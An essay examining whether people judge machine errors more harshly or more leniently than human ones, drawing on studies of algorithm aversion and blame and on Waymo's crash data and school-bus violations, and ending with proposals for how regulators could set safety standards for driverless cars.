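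To measure the harm this can do, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people assign mathematics problems to a human or an AI system. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy, using humans for the easy problems and AI for the hard ones, would solve 72% of an equal mix, compared with 66% for using AI for everything. After 60 rounds of practice with feedback, 34% of participants still chose AI for everything when the system was named Morgan and seemed to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented the same system as a "black box". A human-like appearance apparently encouraged people to assume that the AI's abilities followed the human pattern.

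Vafa and colleagues found a similar danger in larger models. They compared people's expectations, as their program predicted them, with the actual answers of eight LLMs. GPT-4 matched expectations best when a wrong answer cost no more than a missed opportunity. When wrong answers were far more costly, it did worst, though only by a small margin. GPT-4 could answer more questions than the others, but its successes led people to expect too much of it. (All eight models are now old, and people may have learned since then what to expect.)

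Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people can prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, for example when estimating quantities. Their review of earlier research suggests that the preference depends on the subject. People relied on friends more than on software to recommend books, films and jokes, but agreed more with an argument about a logic problem when they thought it came from a computer.

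This preference is compatible with algorithm aversion, as results from Dietvorst and colleagues help explain. Participants who hadn't seen the model's forecasts were more confident in the model than in the human, while those who had seen its mistakes rated the two about equally. People can therefore start with too much faith in a machine and still react too strongly when it errs.

Whether people notice the mistakes therefore matters. Dietvorst and colleagues told participants the true result after every practice forecast, but someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot often never finds out. Researchers call it automation bias when people favour a machine's output over human judgement, and over-reliance when they go along with errors they should have caught. In Sánchez's review, for example, wrong AI advice misled some radiologists and doctors. Dreyfuss and Raux also cite a study in which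 highly trained consultants did worse with GPT-4 than without it when they misjudged which tasks it could do.

So a user might accept ten errors without noticing them, then abandon the tool after noticing the eleventh. The user would be too lenient at first and too harsh later, and neither reaction would reflect how often the tool was wrong.

### Who gets the blame?

People can stop trusting something without blaming it, as they do with a ladder that breaks. When researchers ask about blame, people often judge machines less harshly than they judge humans.

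Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described imaginary crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver was in control, and the other was supposed to step in if something went wrong. Either could be a person or a machine. When the first driver was steering safely and the second swerved into the pedestrian, people put most of the blame on the second driver, and whether that driver was human made no reliable difference.

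In other stories the first driver headed for the pedestrian and the second failed to intervene, so both were at fault. People blamed the human more than the machine, whichever of the two had been in control. The gap was about 17 points on a 100-point scale in the first study, which had 786 participants, 11 points when the stories looked like newspaper articles, and only 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size is uncertain and may be small among the general public.

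The machine in control got 57 points of blame when it shared the car with a human, and 68 for the same mistake when its partner was another machine. The human's presence seems to have drawn some of the blame away from the machine, but people didn't excuse machines in general. Awad and colleagues see a parallel in the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016. A rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence of this. The researchers worry that juries might be too easy on manufacturers after such crashes.

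They leave open why people blame the machine less. People may be unsure whether a machine can deserve blame. That would also fit two findings Longoni and colleagues mention in their review: discrimination by an algorithm causes less moral outrage than discrimination by a person, and people forgive a company more readily when an algorithm caused the harm.

This leniency is reasonable if blame means moral condemnation, because a car can't feel guilty or mean any harm. It is less reasonable if blame determines who has to fix the problem, because the car's designers can change it.

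### How safe should a driverless car be?

People who judge a driverless car leniently after a crash may still refuse to ride in one. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked how safe a driverless car would have to be before people would use it. Across three studies with 4,566 participants, people demanded that driverless cars be safer than human drivers. They also overestimated how safely they themselves drove, and those who rated their own driving as safer demanded more safety from driverless cars.

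Those findings suggest two separate reasons for rejecting a driverless car. Suppose an average driver believes she crashes half as often as average. She will refuse a car that crashes 30% less often than average because she thinks it would put her in more danger, when it would actually make her safer. She is wrong about her own driving, but she isn't applying a double standard to machines, because by the same reasoning she should refuse a lift from a human driver with that record.

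People demand more of a driverless car than of another human driver. Overconfidence in their own driving can't explain this, since their driving is the same in both cases. They are clearly applying a different standard to machines, but opinion surveys can't settle whether it is justified. Shariff and colleagues attribute the demand partly to algorithm aversion, and found the biases hard to overcome.

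### When people are harsher and when they are softer

The experiments on Dewey and the diagram tool can't show a double standard, because they had no human for comparison. The best evidence that people judge machines more harshly comes from Dietvorst and colleagues' study with a human stranger and from the studies of government algorithms, which used the same task or story for the human and the machine. The best evidence that people judge machines less harshly comes from studies of cars controlled jointly by a human and a machine, where both made the same mistake.

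These studies show that people sometimes judge machine errors more harshly than human ones and sometimes more gently. They tend to be harsher when they have seen a machine err and must decide whether to keep relying on it, or when they think other machines share the fault. They tend to be gentler when a human is also to blame. Machine errors can also go unpenalized because many people trust machines beforehand and nobody points the errors out. Most of the measured differences in how people judge humans and machines are modest, so a general claim that "people can't forgive machines" goes well beyond the evidence.

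We know less about current LLMs. The studies that compared people with machines used statistical formulas, imaginary algorithms or a 2023 chatbot, and today's users have much more experience of AI. A better test would give everyone the same written advice, with mistakes in it, and tell half of them that it came from an LLM and half that it came from a human expert. The researchers would measure expectations first, reveal the mistakes to only some participants, and then ask separately about trust and blame. If people who had expected equally good advice still lost more trust in the LLM than in the expert, higher initial expectations of the LLM couldn't explain the difference.

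## Should a machine have to do better than the person it replaces?

Surveys find that people want driverless cars to be safer than human drivers, but that doesn't settle whether they should. Asking for more isn't always a double standard. An airline pilot has to pass stricter medical checks than someone who flies a small plane at weekends, and nobody infers that the weekend pilot can't fly. The stricter checks are a condition of carrying passengers. Someone can likewise accept that a car drives as well as a person and still want it to do better before it is allowed to drive without a human driver.

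Anyone who demands that a machine do better than the person it replaces needs reasons, which can be good or bad. Driverless taxis are a useful case for testing those reasons because Waymo publishes data on its crashes and mileage, and its cars have also had a dangerous, well-documented fault.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers the 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its figures imply that human drivers going the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 1,020 crashes that injured someone. Waymo's cars were in about 180, which is 82% fewer. They were in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the expected 58. These figures include every crash, whoever was at fault.

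| Crashes that injured someone | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| No other vehicle or person involved | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The expected figures come from police records, which Waymo's researchers adjusted. They counted only passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, and they excluded freeways because Waymo's own figures do. They gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most, since crowded streets have more crashes. They also raised the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes.

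Without that last adjustment, which raises the human rate by almost half, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo made no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag went off, and its cars had 82% fewer of those too.

Another worry is that Waymo's cars are newer than most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving recent cars with modern safety features. The age of the cars therefore explains very little. (Waymo collaborated on that comparison with the insurer Swiss Re.)

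Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the US, reached a similar result with a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They read reports of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%. They could then compare those crashes with police records without estimating how many crashes human drivers leave unreported. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers (confidence interval 60% to 75%). They were in 81% fewer crashes that injured someone.

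The 81% figure is close to Waymo's 82%, but the two analyses use very different crash rates for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to busy streets, whereas the IIHS researchers used police-reported crashes across the whole urban area. They also left out Waymo crashes too minor for most people to report. By their figures, Waymo had about 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, not 90%. Waymo does much better than human drivers by both methods, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

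Rear-end crashes show the smallest reduction in the table. In 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the Waymo car was in front. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found the same pattern across all the companies required to report crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, a driverless car hit another vehicle about once for every eight times that one hit a driverless car. Driverless cars might provoke some of these crashes by braking abruptly. Jang looked for signs of this and found none, but the crash reports aren't enough to rule it out.

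Driverless cars have fewer injury crashes partly because many of the cars are empty. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside. In Jang's sample of serious crashes, someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang considered only driverless cars with someone inside, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. A city can fairly count this as a benefit because fewer people get hurt, but it doesn't make the ride any safer for a passenger. However, empty cars can't explain why Waymo has so few crashes in which airbags go off, since Waymo says its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

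### The cars that passed school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025 news outlets reported that a Waymo car in Georgia hadn't done so. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the reason.

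The school district in Austin, Texas, soon documented 19 more cases with cameras on its buses. In one, according to a district letter quoted in Government Technology, a Waymo car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) explains that the cars would slow down or stop for a school bus but sometimes set off again too early. Waymo updated the software by 17 November and said that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. The Austin school district reported five more cases later that month. In December Waymo issued a formal recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles according to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. As a software recall, it made official an update the cars already had and didn't take them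 off the road.

The violations continued. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a human assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the assistant wrongly answered "No" and the car drove on. Investigators found that six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus during that stop. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations happened after the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

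Waymo had a good average safety record, but its cars also had a fault around school buses. People found the fault by looking at particular incidents. The average couldn't have revealed it, because it is based on crashes, and none of the cases known by January had led to one. Even if a car had seriously injured a child, Waymo's reduction in serious crashes would only have fallen from 95% to 93%.

Waymo might still be right that its cars are better than people around school buses. Its safety chief says the cars encounter thousands of these buses every week (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). A few dozen known violations could therefore be a low rate, though cameras in two school districts won't have caught every case. Five other vehicles also passed the bus in January, which suggests that human drivers aren't a demanding standard. The bus cameras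 could help settle the matter if someone counted how many vehicles encountered a stopped bus and how many passed it, separately for Waymo and for everyone else.

### Reasons to ask for more

A careless human driver endangers the people near one car, but a faulty software release puts the same flaw into thousands of cars. The school-bus fault was one example. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another, in which two generations of Waymo's system might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road.

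Shared faults are a good reason for a safety margin, but not a huge one. Suppose a company updates its cars' software every month, and each update has a 1% chance of making the cars ten times as dangerous until the next one. The average danger over many months rises by 9%. A fleet that was normally 10% safer than human drivers would lose nearly all of its advantage, but one that was normally 80% safer would still be 78% safer. The company could also reduce the risk by trying each update on a few cars first.

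Copying also has an advantage, because a company can send a repair to every car within days, which no one can do with human drivers. But an inadequate repair can spread as easily as the original fault did, so the advantage depends on someone checking that the repair works.

Another argument for a higher bar is that nobody can punish a car. A driver fined for passing a school bus will probably be more careful next time, while the threat of a fine can't deter the car's software. But the company can respond to fines, lawsuits and the loss of its permits, perhaps more strongly than a person would. Teoh and colleagues recall that Uber's and Cruise's driverless programmes each shut down after one notorious crash. If the company pays for the harm its cars do, it already has a reason to prevent that harm, and requiring the cars to crash less often than people adds little incentive.

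It can still be hard to say who is responsible. In the January incident, one could blame the software for needing help, the assistant for giving the wrong answer, or Waymo for letting a single wrong answer send the car past the bus. The law can deal with this by holding the company responsible for all three. A higher safety standard wouldn't help, because even if the car crashed half as often, we would still have to decide whom to blame for each crash.

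A third worry is that a new technology may help the people who choose it while endangering others. A passenger chooses to ride in a Waymo, but a child getting off a bus near one hasn't agreed to the risk. Suppose a city's drivers and passengers suffer 900 injuries a year and its pedestrians suffer 100. If driverless cars changed those figures to 400 and 200, total injuries would fall by 40%, but pedestrian injuries would double. The pedestrians could reasonably object, even though they had never agreed to the risk from human drivers either.

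Waymo's figures don't suggest that risk has shifted to pedestrians as a whole, since its cars were in 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers were. The evidence on cyclists was unclear until recently. Teoh and colleagues found only three crashes with cyclists, which gave Waymo a rate 19% higher than that of human drivers, but the true rate could have been anywhere from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's later figures, which cover over five times as many miles, show a large reduction. Children at bus stops are a much smaller group, and we have no comparable figures for them. Worries about shifting risk are therefore a reason to check each group separately rather than to set a higher bar for everyone.

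The strongest reason to ask more of machines is that engineers can improve them. This is close to Marcus's point that we build machines to do what we can't. If a company knows about a fault in its self-driving cars and can repair it cheaply, it can't excuse the fault by saying the cars are safer than human drivers on average. Similarly, a carmaker couldn't excuse defective brakes by pointing out that its cars were still much safer than those of 50 years ago.

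A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows that our judgment of a machine can depend heavily on whether we count what its engineers could have changed. On 23 January, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near an elementary school, causing minor injuries. Blad reports that, according to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit her. Waymo estimated, using its own model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. If that's right, the car reacted much better than a good driver would have.

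But the comparison begins when the child came into view, with both drivers already going 17 miles an hour. A careful person who saw children and a crossing guard outside a school might have slowed down before that. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools at those times of day, which Waymo can change. Teoh and colleagues make a related distinction between how people drive on average and how well a person could drive. They think both are legitimate standards, and they write that a lower crash rate than people's doesn't by itself make a driverless car "safe".

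### What waiting costs

Holding machines to a higher standard has a downside, because people go on driving until the machines meet it. Nidhi Kalra, who had earlier calculated how far driverless cars would have to be driven to prove their safety, tried to estimate the harm from waiting in a 2017 study with David Groves. They compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Their model included how fast people would adopt the cars and how fast the cars would improve.

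*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios that RAND examined. In one, cars that are 10% safer than people go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of all miles by 2060, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, the cars go on sale only in 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People adopt them faster, within 30 years instead of 40, but by 2070 the cars have saved only 580,000 lives, about half a million fewer than in the first scenario.

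These two scenarios are illustrations, but the general result didn't depend on them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* quotes the researchers' finding that the permissive policy saved more lives in the long term under every combination of conditions they explored. In the short term it did so under nearly all of them. (RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of a driverless-car company, and says that neither he nor the company influenced the work.)

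The slightly safer cars would save few of these lives directly. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. At that rate, cars that are 10% safer and do 5% of the driving would prevent about 185 deaths a year, while cars that are 90% safer and do 80% of the driving would prevent about 27,000. Almost all of the benefit of starting early therefore comes from getting much safer cars into wide use sooner, and the argument depends on whether early sales would speed that up.

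Kalra and Groves assumed that driverless cars would improve faster if they were widely used, because their software learns from miles on the road. Waymo's history supports this only in part. Its cars learned by driving, but it reached its present safety record with a few thousand taxis, not millions of privately owned cars. A regulator could therefore be strict about general sale and still let companies improve their cars in limited services. But people would wait longer before the cars could prevent most road deaths, even if the cars improved just as fast.

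Public reaction could also undo the benefit of an early start. RAND quotes Kalra as saying that a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry, and that the right bar is probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. Waymo may already be beyond most of that range. Its reduction in injury crashes would meet a 75% rule, while the IIHS figure of 68% for all reportable crashes would fall slightly short. But Kalra and Groves counted deaths, and Waymo hasn't driven far enough to show a reduction in deaths.

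### Do we excuse human drivers because we are used to them?

Jonathan Adkins heads GHSA, an association of state road-safety offices. In its *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), he complains that the public has expected driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" human driving that kills more than 36,000 Americans a year.

This isn't entirely fair to the public, because we don't simply accept what human drivers do. They have to pass a test and buy insurance, and some go to prison. But Adkins has a point about the deaths we could prevent and don't. Devices that stop a drunk person from starting a car have existed for decades, and most cars still don't have one. If a company sold driverless cars that behaved like drunk drivers on Saturday nights, regulators would ban them within days. Drivers would resent having to blow into a tube every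 morning, which is a reason to hesitate, but familiarity probably explains some of the difference too.

If so, we could be consistent by being stricter about people rather than more relaxed about machines. Austin could fine the drivers of the other five vehicles and insist that Waymo fix its software.

Adkins also wants us to judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles rather than by "a single viral video" or an isolated incident. That is good advice for estimating how often they crash, but it would have been a mistake to follow it with school buses, because news reports of one car's behaviour around a bus led to an investigation that found many more cases.

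### Should machines have to explain themselves better than people do?

Philosophers have had a similar argument about explanations. When an algorithm helps to decide who gets a loan or who leaves prison early, critics often object that nobody can see how it reached its decision. John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan replied in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that the demand for transparency may rest on an overly flattering view of people. People are often unaware of what influenced their decisions, and the reasons they give afterwards may not be the real ones, yet we don't require a judge to explain a ruling by describing what happened in their brain.

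Zerilli and colleagues think that algorithmic decisions should come with the kind of explanation we expect from people. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that we usually explain what people do by what they believe and want, without describing how their brains work. A comparable explanation for refusing a loan could be that the applicant's debts were too large for her income. She could then dispute the figures or pay off some of the debt, while a diagram of the algorithm's internal connections would not help her.

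In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that in some situations we should require more transparency from algorithms than from people. They think this has consequences for automated transport in particular.

The school-bus cases suggest that each side is right about a different use of explanations. For the January incident, the kind of explanation people ordinarily give was very informative. The car set off because someone had told it that the bus's signals were off. Investigators could learn this from the record of the exchange, without studying the car's neural networks. The human assistant's answer may be harder to explain, because a person who looked at a picture of a school bus and typed "No" may not know why they did.

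But an engineer who has to repair 3,000 cars needs more than the kind of reason a human driver would normally give, such as "I judged that the way was clear." The engineer needs to know whether the software failed to detect the stop arm, lost track of it after a few seconds or gave it too little weight, because each fault needs a different repair. We can reasonably ask for this detail because a machine's records make it available and because the answer applies to every car with the same software, whereas even a perfect account of one human driver's brain would help us with only that driver.

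It isn't always justified to demand a fuller explanation of a machine's decisions than of a person's, particularly if the demand would lead to much more harm. Suppose that engineers could fully explain one driving system, which prevented 50% of the injuries that human drivers cause, but not another, which prevented 80%. For every 1,000 injuries that human drivers would cause, choosing the first system over the second would mean 300 more people hurt. The second system would need very good test results and close monitoring, since its faults would be harder to find and repair, but rejecting it only because nobody could fully explain it would be hard to defend to the people hurt as a result.

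### What a regulator could require

The arguments for a higher bar mostly support particular safeguards rather than one very demanding average. A regulator could start by requiring a crash rate clearly below the human rate in the same area, by enough to allow for a bad update. This would require companies to publish their mileage. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because federal rules make companies report crashes but not miles, and other companies publish little or nothing. The researchers recommend compulsory figures for each month and place, with separate figures for driving with and without human supervision. The regulator could then check injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and passengers separately, as far as the data allow.

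It could also set limits on specific faults that might lead to a disaster, even if they haven't yet caused a crash. For example, it could require that fewer than one in 1,000 encounters with a stopped school bus end in an illegal pass. A company could show this, by the rule of three, with about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation. Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so the test might take a few weeks even if only some of those buses have their signals on. The company would have to let outsiders check its footage, perhaps against the cameras on the buses.

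A car that failed the test wouldn't have to come off the road completely. Austin's schools asked Waymo to stop driving only while their buses were picking up or dropping off children. In November 2025, an NHTSA official emailed the company to ask whether it would do so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). A restriction like this protects the children at risk from the fault and keeps most of the benefit of the cars. It also avoids most of the harm that Kalra and Groves warned about, because the cars can keep driving and improving for the rest of the day.

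Finally, a regulator could require companies to investigate single incidents, even when nobody was hurt. If a driverless car illegally passes a school bus, the company should search its records for similar cases, work out which cars share the fault, and show on new cases that the repair has worked. The police can fine a human driver for the same offence and close the case, but asking more of the company is justified because thousands of other cars may be about to make the same mistake.

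Someone buying an AI system for other work could ask for much the same. An insurance company that wants software to assess claims should find out how often the software and its own staff are wrong on the kinds of claim it receives. It should also decide which errors it won't tolerate, however rare, such as rejecting people's claims because of where they live. If a customer complains of that, the company should resubmit the claim with a different address and see whether the decision changes, rather than reply that the software is 97% accurate.
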